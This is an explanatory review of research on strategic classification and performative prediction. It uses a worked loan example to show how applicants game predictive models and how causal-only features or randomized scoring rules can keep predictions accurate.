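# Causal and invariant features as a defence against manipulated inputs to predictive models

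## Background: strategic responses, performative prediction and causal features

Banks, employers, insurers and universities use predictive models to decide whom to lend to, hire, cover or admit. Anyone who knows roughly how such a model works can change their inputs to score better, which researchers call a strategic response. These responses may break the patterns that the model learned from old data. One proposed defence is to predict only from features that cause the outcome. A loan applicant who raises their predicted chance of repayment by changing a cause of repayment also becomes more likely to repay, so the prediction should stay roughly right. How well this works depends on how the features, the outcome and any unmeasured variables are connected. It also depends on what is meant by "predicting from causes", which has two meanings in the literature.

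*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the ideas in this section with a loan example. A bank predicts repayment from an applicant's income and education. Income is a causal feature because changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the chance of repayment. Education is a non-causal feature. It correlates with repayment only because family background, which the bank cannot observe, raises both. The example assumes that education has no effect on income, though in reality it presumably does.

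Some invented numbers make the example easier to work with. Count income in units of $10,000 a year, and let an applicant's capacity to repay equal income plus background, where background averages zero. Applicants with a capacity of 5 or more repay. Education equals two years, plus background, plus unrelated variation of the same size as background. Half of the variation in education is therefore noise, so an extra year signals only half a point of background on average. A bank that runs a regression on past borrowers arrives at this rule:

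predicted capacity = income + ½ × (education − 2)

It approves everyone whose predicted capacity reaches 5.

### The strategic classification game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard model of how people respond strategically to a predictive model. It opens with the example of a school that finds that the number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor of a child's success. Once the school uses that number for admissions, parents can raise it by buying books that no one reads.

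Hardt and colleagues turn this into a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which returns 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant knows f, starts from an input x, and may change it to another input x′ at a cost c(x, x′) that both players know. Contestant then picks the best response:

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Jury's payoff is the share of people whom f classifies correctly after they have changed their inputs. Jury chooses f first and cannot change it afterwards, which makes this a Stackelberg game. Jury therefore has to anticipate how people will respond to f. Hardt and colleagues do not think that keeping the classifier secret is a robust alternative, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

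An applicant with an income of 4 and two years of education has a predicted capacity of 4, one point short. Suppose raising her income by one unit takes 1.5 units of effort, in longer hours or a harder job, while earning a year's worth of course certificates takes 0.4. Two years' worth of certificates would add one point to her prediction.

| Choice | Predicted capacity | Decision (f) | Cost | f minus cost | True capacity |
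|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | unchanged |
| Raise income by one unit | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | up by 1 |
| Add two years of education | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | unchanged |

She buys only the certificates, because every point gained through income costs more than one gained through education. The bank lends to her, but her capacity to repay has not changed.

An applicant in this game gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so none spends 2 or more on manipulation, and this limit is called the manipulation budget. Góis and colleagues also let the budget grow after the bank has chosen its model, because an applicant with much to gain from a loan may manipulate their features more than anyone in the historical data did.

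The bank can respond without any causal reasoning by raising its cut-off from 5 to 7.5, because a budget of 2 buys just under 2.5 points' worth of certificates. Except for anyone exactly at the cut-off, it then approves the same people it would have approved if nobody had moved. But everyone who starts between 5 and 7.5 now has to buy useless certificates to get a loan that the old rule would have given them without any. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) criticises much of the earlier work on these grounds. It argues that methods that treat every response as an attack can be too conservative, at the expense of the people being scored.

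Hardt and colleagues' game scores the classifier against the correct label for the *original* input, so it assumes that nothing Contestant does can change that label. This is reasonable when someone buys books and leaves them unread, but not when an applicant takes a better-paid job, which may change the correct label.

### Performative prediction

Using a model can alter the data by prompting strategic responses, but it can also do so in other ways. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a single framework for all such cases. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

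In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average error on data from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a map D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

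The parameters now affect the data as well as the predictions, and this changes which model is best. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. The chance of heads depends on a visible feature x, equal to 1 or −1, and on the model's prediction. If the chance of heads is ½ + 0.2x + 0.1θx and the model predicts ½ + θx, the best θ under squared error is 0.25. It would be 0.2 if the prediction had no influence. The larger θ moves the chance of heads further from ½, which makes the coin easier to predict.

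Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, call this second route to low risk *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. A bank can lower its performative risk by understanding its present applicants better or by changing applicants so that their repayment is easier to predict. A rule that leads people to raise their incomes may have the second effect.

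Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) has a known recipe. Draw a person from the population as it would be without any model, replace their features with their best response to model θ, and leave the outcome alone. The classifier with the lowest performative risk is then Jury's best move in the Stackelberg game. Perdomo and colleagues simulated the recipe on a credit-scoring dataset, with costs that grow with the square of the change. The best response there takes a simple form:

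x′ = x − εθ

Each borrower shifts each changeable feature in proportion to its weight in the model. The sign is negative because the score is a probability of default, which borrowers want to lower, and ε is larger when features are easier to change. So the amount of manipulation depends on the weights the bank chooses. The general framework of performative prediction doesn't require a cost function. Its main theorems assume that similar models lead to similar data and that the loss meets conditions such as smoothness and strong convexity (a bowl-like curve with a single lowest point). Much of that literature studies repeated retraining, which can settle on a model that stops changing but doesn't have the lowest performative risk.

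*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) allows a person's outcome to change when they respond to the model. The outcome depends on observed causal features and unobserved causes, and it is recalculated after the response from the new causal features and the original unobserved causes. If an applicant raises her income, her capacity to repay changes, while unobserved causes such as her family's support stay the same. Buying certificates does not change her capacity to repay, because certificates are not a causal feature. A model in this setting has to anticipate both how people will change their features and how those changes will affect the outcome.

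### Causal graphs, interventions and hidden common causes

Causal graphs are the usual way to keep track of this. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables and noise, and an arrow runs from A to B when A appears in the equation for B. In the loan example, arrows run from income to repayment and from background to both repayment and education, but none runs from education to any other variable.

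An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Setting education to four years means replacing "two years, plus background, plus noise" with "four". Background does not change, because education does not appear in its equation, so repayment does not change either. Among observed applicants with equal incomes, those with four years of education have on average one point more capacity than those with two, but giving a two-year applicant two more years would not raise her capacity. A regression on past borrowers estimates the observed difference, while a strategic response is an intervention.

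A confounder, or hidden common cause, is an unobserved variable that affects both a feature and the outcome. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) describes how a confounder misleads a bank that follows ordinary statistical practice. The bank's regression gives weight to a visible feature that does not affect the outcome, because that feature is correlated with a hidden one that does. Applicants then change the visible feature without changing the hidden one, and the correlation that justified the weight breaks down.

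A feature can also be non-causal because the outcome causes it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that screens job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions raises skill if contributing makes people better engineers, but if skilled engineers simply contribute more, it increases contributions without improving skill. Both explanations can fit the same hiring data equally well.

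### Gaming and improvement

With a graph in hand, one can say precisely what separates the applicant who earns more from the one who buys certificates. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = E<sub>X</sub> E[ Y<sub>X := Δ(x, f)</sub> ({X = x}) ] − E[Y]

The first term is the average outcome Y that people would have had if an intervention had changed each person's features from x to their best response Δ(x, f). Subtracting the average outcome without any response gives I(f), the average change in the true outcome that the model induces.

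Under the bank's regression rule, every applicant who responds does so through education, so I(f) is zero. Suppose the bank instead ignores education and approves anyone with an income of 5 or more. A budget of 2 is enough to raise income by just under 1.33 units, so applicants who earn between about 3.67 and 5 raise their incomes to 5. If a fifth of all applicants are in that range and their incomes rise by two thirds of a unit on average, I(f) is about 0.13. The applicant from the table is one of them. She uses 1.5 of her budget, has a payoff of −0.5 instead of −1, and can now be expected to repay.

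Miller and colleagues say that f incentivises improvement when I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. This is rather coarse for a whole population, because a model to which nobody responds counts as incentivising gaming, and the average can be positive even when many people only bought certificates. The terms are more useful for single responses, where improvement means raising the true outcome and gaming means raising the prediction without improving the true outcome.

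Whether people game a model or improve the outcome it predicts depends on how hard each change is to make, as well as on the causal graph. Miller and colleagues show that a model can encourage improvement even if it uses only a non-causal feature. In their example, a feature X causes the outcome Y, Y causes a second feature Z, and the model uses only Z. For instance, X could be study, Y knowledge and Z an exam mark. If studying and raising the mark together takes less effort than raising the mark alone, people do both, and their knowledge increases even though study is not an input to the model.

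Rewarding a feature that causes better outcomes can still make outcomes worse overall. Shavit and colleagues imagine a car insurer that sees whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or holds a motorcycle licence, but cannot see how defensively the customer drives. In their example, getting the licence directly lowers expected accident costs by one unit, because licence holders understand motorcyclists better, but it also makes people thrill-seekers, which raises those costs by two units. A discount for the licence would therefore make the roads more dangerous. Buying a new car has no direct effect on accident costs, but it improves safety because people drive more carefully to protect the car. Driving a minivan helps predict safety because worried parents drive minivans, but buying one does not make anyone a safer driver.

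An insurer would therefore reward a different feature depending on whether it wants safer drivers, accurate prices or the true causal effects. Horowitz and Rosenfeld argue that any change in outcomes can reduce a predictive model's accuracy, including an improvement that the model did not predict.

### Two versions of the causal defence

The simpler version of the defence is a causal-only predictor, which the bank fits in the usual way but using only the causal features. Góis and colleagues study this version, considering only classifiers whose output does not depend on the non-causal features. They reason that the mechanism from income and background to repayment stays the same however applicants respond, whereas the relation between education and repayment shifts as soon as applicants start buying certificates.

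The other version uses the causal coefficients themselves, meaning the amount by which the outcome changes when a feature changes by one unit. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, write the outcome as

y = x · θ* + o

where θ* holds the causal coefficients and o collects everything else that affects the outcome. This version of the defence sets the model's weights equal to θ*. Harris and colleagues do say in general terms that predictions rooted in causal relations block gaming, but what they prove about these particular weights concerns fairness: people who start with the same values on the causal features, and are equally able to improve them, get similar predictions. A non-causal feature has a coefficient of zero, so it drops out here as well. The weights on the remaining features may differ from those of a causal-only predictor, because ordinary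 regression does not generally find θ*. When o is correlated with the features, as it is when background affects both, regression credits the features with part of the work that o does.

In the loan example, the two versions agree. Background has no effect on income, so a regression of repayment on income alone gives a slope of 1, which is also the causal coefficient. If background also raises income, as it surely does in practice, and accounts for half of the variation in income, the regression slope becomes 1.5. Income's effect on repayment contributes 1 to this slope, and its correlation with family background contributes the other 0.5. An applicant who takes a second job and earns one unit more therefore sees her predicted capacity rise by 1.5 but her true capacity by only 1. The bank overestimates her improvement even though it has removed every non-causal feature.

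Using the causal coefficient of 1 would predict her gain correctly, but it would make predictions less accurate for applicants who have not responded to the model. Among those applicants, high income is a sign of a supportive background, and the causal coefficient ignores that information. With the standard deviation of background set to one unit, the average squared error is 0.5 for the slope of 1.5 and 1 for the causal coefficient. If all applicants then raise their incomes by the same amount and the bank does not refit its model, the causal coefficient becomes more accurate only once that amount exceeds about 1.4 units, or $14,000 a year.

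The first version requires the bank to know which features are causes, and the second requires it to know how large their effects are. The bank often can't learn either from past data alone. Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for designing models that bring about improvement must, in effect, work out which variables cause which.

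## How manipulation shifts the data, and what a causal-only predictor keeps fixed

A model that a bank fitted to past borrowers can go wrong in two ways once applicants respond to it. The mix of applicants can change, so that many more have an income of exactly 5, for example. The repayment rate at that income may also change. Statisticians call a change in the mix alone covariate shift. This is the easier problem, because a bank that has correctly estimated the repayment rate at each income can keep using its estimates. Horowitz and Rosenfeld work out which features lead to which problem.

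An example with six applicants illustrates their argument. As before, capacity is income plus background, and applicants with a capacity of 5 or more repay. To keep the numbers small, education here equals two years plus background, with no noise.

| Applicant | Income | Background (hidden) | Education | Capacity | Repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1 | 1 | 3 | no |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | no |
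| C | 4 | +1 | 3 | 5 | yes |
| D | 5 | −1 | 1 | 4 | no |
| E | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | yes |
| F | 5 | +1 | 3 | 6 | yes |

Assume the bank's past borrowers followed the same pattern. A unit of income still costs 1.5, a year of education costs 0.4, and everyone spends less than 2.

### When the model uses only non-causal features

Suppose the bank looks only at education. Everyone with three years has repaid in the past, so the bank approves applicants with three years or more. A and D buy two years' worth of certificates, and B and E buy one. All six now have three years of education, but only C, E and F repay. The number of people with three years has risen from two to six, and their repayment rate has fallen from 100% to 50%. Both the inputs and their relation to the outcome have changed, because buying certificates raised the applicants' years of education without changing whether they repay.

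Horowitz and Rosenfeld express this in two formulas, given here with sums in place of their integrals. P is the distribution before the bank deploys its model f, and P<sub>f</sub> is the distribution afterwards:

P<sub>f</sub>(x′) = Σ P(x)

P<sub>f</sub>(y | x′) = Σ [P(x) / P<sub>f</sub>(x′)] · P(y | x)

Both sums run over every starting value x from which people end up at x′, including x′ itself if people who start there stay there. The new repayment rate at x′ is therefore an average of the old rates at those starting values, weighted by how many people came from each. A third of the applicants who now have three years of education started with one year, a third with two and a third with three. The old repayment rates at those levels were 0, ½ and 1, so the new rate at three years is ½.

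Collecting more data would not help the bank tell these applicants apart, since A and C now have the same education. But non-causal features have one advantage, which is that changing them changes nobody's outcome, so the bank can work out the best rule in advance from the old data if it knows how people will respond. For instance, it could demand seven years of education. C and F can reach that for 1.6, while everyone else would have to spend at least 2. The bank would then approve two good borrowers and wrongly reject only E.

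### When the model uses only causal features

Now suppose the bank looks only at income and approves anyone with an income of 5, where two thirds of past borrowers repaid. A, B and C each raise their income by one unit, which lifts their capacities to 4, 5 and 6. All six applicants then have an income of 5. Four of them repay, so the repayment rate is still two thirds.

The formulas show why. Let h be the true rule that determines the outcome y from the causal features x<sub>c</sub> and the hidden causes u. If the two are independent, then

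before the response: P(y | x<sub>c</sub>) = Σ P(u), over every u for which h(x<sub>c</sub>, u) = y

after the response: P<sub>f</sub>(y | x′<sub>c</sub>) = Σ P(u), over every u for which h(x′<sub>c</sub>, u) = y

An applicant with an income of 5 repays if their background is 0 or +1, which is true of two thirds of people. The right-hand side does not depend on f, so the repayment rate at each income is the same whatever model the bank deploys. This holds because A, B and C have the same spread of backgrounds as D, E and F, so people who have just reached an income of 5 repay at the same rate as people who have always earned that much.

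A stable relation is useful only if the bank has learned it correctly for the incomes that people move to. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested this with data on users of a social network, some of them spammers. They generated the outcomes themselves, making increases in one causal feature help up to a point and hurt beyond it. This reversal affected the outcomes of only about 5% of the original users. They then trained a model that anticipated how users would move but assumed that outcomes were fixed. It pushed users past the turning point, so that 7.2% of them went from a positive outcome to a negative one. Its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with the 91.2% expected if outcomes had stayed fixed. A causal-only predictor that extended the original slope would make the same mistake.

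### When the model uses both

With no noise in education, a bank that uses both features can predict capacity perfectly among past borrowers, as income plus education minus two. A, B and D all buy certificates if the bank approves everyone whose predicted capacity is at least 5. A and B then have an income of 4 and three years of education, the same as C. The repayment rate for that combination drops from 100% to one third.

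For this general case, Horowitz and Rosenfeld add a weight to the causal-only formula:

P<sub>f</sub>(y | x′) = Σ ν<sub>f</sub>(u; x′) · P(u), over every u for which h(x′<sub>c</sub>, u) = y

The weight ν<sub>f</sub> is the share of people with background u among those who end up at x′, divided by their share of the whole population. A third of all applicants have a background of +1. Before the response, everyone with C's features had that background, so the weight was 3. Afterwards only a third do, so the weight is 1. Horowitz and Rosenfeld treat weights close to one as a sign that little more than the inputs has shifted, which is right only if the features revealed nothing about the hidden causes before the response. Here the weight fell to exactly one because the certificates destroyed the information about background that education used to carry.

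### Zero error beyond the maximum gap

The income-only bank has a stable repayment rate, but it still lends to A and D, who default. Góis and colleagues prove that a bank can avoid all such errors by setting a stricter requirement on the causal features, if applicants can meet it.

Góis and colleagues start from what they call the ambiguous region, the values of the causal features at which the outcome could go either way depending on the hidden causes. With backgrounds between −1 and +1, an applicant who earns less than 4 always defaults and one who earns 6 or more always repays, so incomes from 4 up to 6 are ambiguous. The maximum gap is the furthest that anyone in this region must move to get above it, which here is two units of income. They measure cost as distance, so they can compare the gap directly with the manipulation budget. In the loan example, each unit costs 1.5, so crossing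 the gap costs 3.

Suppose the bank requires an income of 6 and applicants have a budget just above 3. The proof then goes through the applicants group by group:

- People who already earn 6 or more do nothing, and they repay.
- People in the ambiguous region raise their income to 6, and they repay whatever their background.
- People who earn less than 4 either raise their income to 6 and repay, or stay where they are. The bank correctly rejects those who stay.

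The error is therefore zero, and it stays zero for any larger budget, because more money for manipulation only brings more people up to an income of 6. The rule that demands seven years of education fails as soon as the budget rises slightly above 2, because B can then afford the five years of certificates he needs, and the bank lends to someone who will default.

With the original budget of 2, the guarantee does not apply. D, E and F raise their incomes to 6 and repay, but A, B and C cannot reach 6, so the bank wrongly rejects C. That is one error in six, compared with two in six when the bank requires an income of 5. To reach zero error, the bank must set its income requirement at the top of the ambiguous region as well as drop education, but ordinary training on past borrowers gives it no reason to choose that requirement.

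Góis and colleagues work through a similar case with a hidden variable that takes two values and a maximum gap of 0.5. The linear rule that fits the old data best gives some weight to the non-causal feature. With a budget of 0.5, it wrongly approves 16% of the population once people have responded, while the demanding causal-only rule makes no errors. Part of this difference arises because the rule fitted to old data does not account for any response. The theorem's guarantee covers only budgets of 0.5 or more, but in this example the same causal-only rule is already the best linear rule at a budget of one third. Just below that budget, the best linear rule uses the non-causal feature. Where the best rule changes from one to the other, each misclassifies about 4% of people.

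### Three parts of the loss

In reality, repayment also depends on chance, so no income guarantees it. For this case, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result about a bank that trains only on data from before the response. They measure its performance by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of 1 bit per person. A model that is confident and wrong can have a far larger loss.

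Let g be an applicant's true chance of repaying given their income and background. Let f̂ be the best classifier for the old data, and f* the best classifier for the data that f̂ produces, using the same features. The loss after the response then has three parts, each averaged over the new data:

incomplete information = E[ KL(g ‖ f*) ]

transfer error = E[ g log(f* / f̂) + (1 − g) log((1 − f*) / (1 − f̂)) ]

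entropy = E[ H(g) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability is from another, and H(g) is the uncertainty that remains when the true chance is g. Incomplete information is the loss that even a refitted model would have because its inputs leave out the hidden causes. Transfer error is the additional loss from using the old model instead of the refitted one. Entropy is the loss due to chance, which would remain even if the bank knew everyone's background.

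For a causal-only predictor, f̂ and f* both equal the repayment rate at each income. That rate does not change when people respond, so the transfer error is zero. There is still an error from incomplete information, because the bank ignores what education reveals about background. This error cannot exceed the entropy of the hidden causes.

A classifier that uses all the features has less error from incomplete information than a causal-only one, because education may still help predict background after people have bought certificates, but its transfer error has no upper limit. Suppose the bank approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying reaches some threshold. Everyone who responds moves exactly to the threshold, so the model gives them that probability. If only half of them repay, and the bank sees nothing that distinguishes the two halves, the transfer error per responding applicant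 is 0.74 bits for a threshold of 90%, 2.33 bits for 99% and 3.98 bits for 99.9%. Góis and colleagues show that this error grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, whenever some of the people who moved might default. Cheaper certificates and larger budgets increase the error, because more people then reach the threshold by gaming.

This result means that the loss of the classifier that uses everything has no general ceiling, not that it is always high. The lack of a ceiling is also partly due to the use of cross-entropy. If the bank kept every prediction between 1% and 99%, the loss on any applicant would be at most about 6.6 bits. The causal-only predictor has a ceiling, but a loose one. Its total loss equals the uncertainty about repayment given income alone, which is at most 1 bit, the same as for a model that gives everyone 50%. The theorem rules out very large losses for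 the causal-only predictor but doesn't show that it will be the more accurate of the two.

### Simulations and semi-synthetic data

Góis and colleagues simulated populations to see when the causal-only predictor does perform better. Each population had one causal feature, one non-causal feature and a hidden variable with two possible values. The hidden variable affected the non-causal feature and the outcome, but not the causal feature. The simulated people could change their features in any direction, with a penalty equal to the distance moved.

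The data depend on how people respond to each candidate model, which rules out the usual gradient-based training. Góis and colleagues used a grid search, trying many combinations of weights for a linear classifier, computing everyone's response to each and keeping the combination with the fewest errors. Over three datasets of 20,000 people, the best classifier's weight on the non-causal feature shrank to zero as the budget grew. Grid search is feasible with two features but impractical with dozens, and the researchers leave practical training methods to future work.

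In another test, they chose the best classifier for one budget and then let people respond with a different one. When the test budget was larger than the training budget, the causal-only classifier remained optimal, while the one using both features made more errors. The causal-only classifier reached zero error once the training budget was at least as large as the maximum gap. This is probably the most useful finding for a bank, which can rarely know how much future applicants will be willing to spend.

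They also trained ordinary logistic regressions on data from before people responded to the model, and varied how hard each feature was to change. When the non-causal feature was much easier to change, the model that used both features did much worse than the causal-only model. When the causal feature was much easier to change, people had little reason to game the non-causal one, so it still revealed the hidden variable and the model that used both features did slightly better.

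The semi-synthetic experiments used real feature values from a public credit-risk dataset, with income as the causal feature and age as the non-causal one. Góis and colleagues generated the hidden variable from age, and the outcome from income and the hidden variable. As before, the best classifier used only income when budgets were large, and classifiers that used age did badly when people's budgets were larger than in training.

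These results add realistic distributions of income and age, but they can't show that the assumed causal graph is right, because the researchers built it into the outcomes. They had little choice, since no real dataset records whether the same person would have repaid with a higher income. Age is an odd feature to manipulate, because a real applicant could only lie about it. Income and age are usually correlated, and if they are in this dataset, the hidden variable was also correlated with income and the patterns held despite that correlation.

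### When hidden causes correlate with the causal feature

Stronger dependence can break the stable relation that the causal-only predictor relies on. Suppose there are six new applicants whose backgrounds helped determine their incomes. Three earn 4 and have backgrounds of −1, −1 and 0, and three earn 5 and have backgrounds of 0, +1 and +1. Only those who earn 5 have the capacity to repay, and all of them do. A bank that looks only at income learns that people who earn 5 always repay.

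When the bank approves everyone with an income of 5, the lower group raise their incomes by one unit. Their capacities become 4, 4 and 5, so only one of them repays. The repayment rate at an income of 5 falls from 100% to two thirds, even though the bank used only a cause of repayment. An income of 5 stops indicating a supportive background when people with other backgrounds reach it. The transfer error is no longer zero, and because the bank was certain that all these people would repay, its cross-entropy is infinite.

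The guarantee on the maximum gap holds despite this problem, because its proof covers every possible background separately, regardless of which backgrounds go with which incomes. If the bank requires an income of 6 and the budget exceeds 3, all six applicants raise their incomes to 6 and repay.

### Enough effort and the right features

The guarantee of zero error also requires that everyone in the ambiguous region be able to leave it, which may not be the case. A single parent who cannot work longer hours may never reach an income of 6, and the bank will reject her even if she would have repaid. The ambiguous region might also have no upper end. If background followed a normal distribution, a few people would default at any income, however high. Góis and colleagues list the assumptions that the region is bounded and that the effort to leave it is acceptable as limitations of their analysis.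 They also study whether applicants are better off under such a demanding rule.

They also assume that moving a causal feature in the favourable direction never makes the outcome worse. Horowitz and Rosenfeld constructed a counterexample in which people have good outcomes only if their features lie within a certain circle, and moving along the causal feature takes them out of it. The best classifier in this case uses only the non-causal feature, because people who respond to it keep their good outcomes. A comparable case in lending would be an applicant who takes a third job and collapses from exhaustion.

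Finally, the bank has to know which features are causal. If it wrongly treats education as a cause, it keeps a feature that people can game, and if it wrongly treats income as a mere correlate, it throws away its best information. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested such mistakes on the spam data and a card-fraud dataset by assigning more and more features to the wrong type. Accuracy fell slowly under their own training algorithm, which keeps both types of feature but treats them differently. Even with every feature wrongly assigned, the algorithm did no worse than a method that ignored the distinction. When they discarded the same features instead, accuracy fell quickly and sharply. A causal-only predictor discards every feature the bank believes is non-causal, so it is especially vulnerable to such mistakes.

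### Advice to rejected applicants

So far the bank has kept its model fixed while applicants responded. In practice banks refit their models, and an applicant who made the changes the old model rewarded may still be rejected by the new one. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. Recourse explanations tell rejected applicants what to change to be accepted. König and colleagues call this advice performatively valid if applicants who would be accepted under the old model after following it are still accepted once the decision maker has refitted the model on data that include people who followed the advice.

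Their running example, like Miller and colleagues' hiring example, is a company that selects software engineers. A master's degree improves applicants' skills, while activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, only reflects them. Rejected applicants could use a tool that generates daily activity. If many do, the refitted model learns that activity no longer indicates skill, and the applicants' effort is wasted.

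König and colleagues first prove that the old and refitted models agree about everyone the old model accepted if and only if, among people with the same current features, knowing who followed the advice would not help predict the outcome. This condition holds for the original six loan applicants, where two thirds of those who raised their income to 5 repay, as do two thirds of those who already earned 5. It fails in the group whose backgrounds affected their incomes, where one third of those who raised their income to 5 repay, compared with all of those who already earned it.

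If there are no hidden common causes, the advice can be invalid for only two reasons. The advice may be to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or effects of the outcome may influence who receives the advice or its content. A company that used only causes in its model and its advice would avoid both problems.

Using effects to make predictions can be harmful even when the advice concerns only a cause. In an example by König and colleagues, half of all applicants have a degree, and qualification depends on the degree and on an unobserved trait, autonomy. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. The company accepts groups in which at least half are qualified, so it accepts people with a degree, of whom 55% are qualified, and rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

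The rejected applicants all have low autonomy, and the company advises them to get a degree. Only about 18% of them are qualified once they have it. If they make up a fifth of the people with degrees in the new data, the qualified share of people with degrees falls to about 48%, and the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. The degree helped some of the rejected applicants, but the company had used GitHub activity to decide whom to reject, so it sent unusually weak applicants to get degrees.

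Advice to change only causes is safe if the unobserved influences are drawn afresh before people reapply, as when a patient's assessment depends on the day's mood. It is also safe if those influences stay the same but combine with the features in a simple way, such as by addition in a linear model. Following advice to change effects always alters the relation between features and outcome, though not always by enough to get people rejected again.

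König and colleagues compared three methods of giving advice in five kinds of simulated data and in a model fitted to real data on college grades. Two of the methods look for the easiest way to change the prediction, and the third looks for the easiest way to improve the outcome. The researchers then refitted the predictive model on data in which a third of the people had followed the advice. In the college setting, acceptance rates for those people fell by nearly 80% under the two methods that target the prediction. Acceptance rates did not change in any setting under the method that targets the outcome. The researchers had made the outcome's effects easier to change than its causes, which guaranteed that the first two methods would recommend gaming, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often gaming would happen elsewhere.

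The theorem about the two sources of invalidity also leaves out cases with hidden common causes, such as the bank's. In the group whose backgrounds affected their incomes, a bank that wants a repayment rate of 80% would advise people who earn 4 to raise their income to 5. After they did, it would refit its model, find a repayment rate of 67% among people who earn 5, and reject them all, including the three who had always repaid.

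## Recovering causal effects from responses to deployed models

A bank often cannot learn from past records which features affect repayment, or by how much. But applicants respond to whatever model it deploys, so if the bank changes the model and tracks incomes, education and repayment afterwards, it is running something close to an experiment.

### Why past data are not enough

Miller and colleagues' proof that designing for improvement requires causal knowledge relies on a hypothetical procedure. Its inputs are the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, and a cost function describing which changes people can feasibly make. It returns a classifier that raises the average outcome, or reports that none exists. Anyone with such a procedure could use it to determine the directions of the arrows in a causal graph.

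Suppose a company knows that open-source contributions and programming skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. It asks the procedure for a classifier that raises skill in an imaginary world where changing one's contributions is free and changing anything else costs more than any decision is worth. There are two possibilities:

- If contributions cause skill, some change in contributions raises average skill, and a classifier can reward exactly that change. The procedure must therefore return a classifier.
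- If skill causes contributions, nothing people do to their contributions affects their skill. The procedure must report failure.

Either answer reveals the direction of the causal link, and repeating the question for every link completes the graph. The classifier may need each person's starting value to reward the right change. The proof therefore adds a copy of the feature that keeps this value because the copy is too difficult for people to change.

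The argument assumes that whenever V causes W, some change to V raises the average of W, though the best change may depend on a person's other features. Miller and colleagues show that this assumption holds, under some technical conditions, when each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails when a cause affects only the spread of outcomes. For example, if the outcome is the feature multiplied by a random number that averages zero, raising the feature makes good and bad outcomes more extreme but leaves the average at zero.

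Data on past applicants cannot, in general, determine which way the links in a causal graph point, so they are not enough for a general procedure of this kind. A bank that needs only one good rule might still find it by chance. Miller and colleagues describe these results as evidence that designing incentives without causal reasoning is unlikely to work, not as hardness results in themselves.

They prove a similar result about cost functions. Several earlier papers assumed that a change costs more if it improves the outcome more, and costs nothing if it doesn't improve the outcome. Anyone who could construct such a function from data would already know the causal graph. In a simple linear case, for example, a feature is non-causal if moving it in either direction costs nothing.

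Shavit and colleagues point out a way around the first result, which concerns a decision maker who has only observational data. A bank can also publish a rule, see how applicants respond and then publish another.

### Scoring rules as instruments

Harris and colleagues use this idea to find causal coefficients even when hidden common causes are present. In their model, applicant t faces a scoring rule with weights θ<sub>t</sub> and puts effort a<sub>t</sub> into changing their features. The features and the outcome are then

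x<sub>t</sub> = b<sub>t</sub> + E<sub>t</sub>a<sub>t</sub>

y<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> · θ* + o<sub>t</sub>

Here b<sub>t</sub> contains the features the applicant would have without any effort, and the matrix E<sub>t</sub> converts effort into changes in features. As before, θ* contains the causal coefficients, and o<sub>t</sub> is everything else that affects the outcome. Someone from a wealthy family may start with better features, find them easier to improve and have a better outcome anyway, so b<sub>t</sub>, E<sub>t</sub> and o<sub>t</sub> can all be correlated, which biases ordinary regression estimates of θ*.

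Applicants choose the effort that maximises their predicted outcome minus half the square of the effort. The best choice is a<sub>t</sub> = E<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>θ<sub>t</sub>, which means that people work harder on whatever the rule rewards more. The rule can therefore serve as an instrument, a source of variation in the features that has nothing to do with applicants' backgrounds. A valid instrument has to meet three conditions:

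- The rule changes the applicants' features.
- The rule affects the outcome only through those features.
- The rule is independent of the applicants' backgrounds.

The first two conditions hold by design in the model of Harris and colleagues. A bank can meet the third by choosing its rules without regard to who is applying.

The loan example shows how this works with income as the only feature. Before any response, income is x = 4 + b, where the baseline b has mean 0 and variance 1. Capacity to repay is y = x + o, where o = 0.5b + e and e is unrelated noise with mean 0 and variance 0.75. The causal coefficient is 1 and ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.5, as in the earlier example with a hidden common cause. The prediction errors differ from those in that example because income here predicts the hidden causes less well.

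The bank now flips a coin to assign each applicant to one of two rules. The first gives income a weight of 1, and the second gives it a weight of 2. Each applicant raises their income by the weight they face, so average income is 5 in the first group and 6 in the second. Because of the coin flip, both groups have the same backgrounds on average, and their average capacities are 5 and 6. One extra unit of income comes with one extra unit of capacity, so the bank correctly estimates the causal coefficient as 1. An ordinary regression on the same applicants would give 1.4, because it also compares people within each group, where those with higher incomes have better backgrounds.

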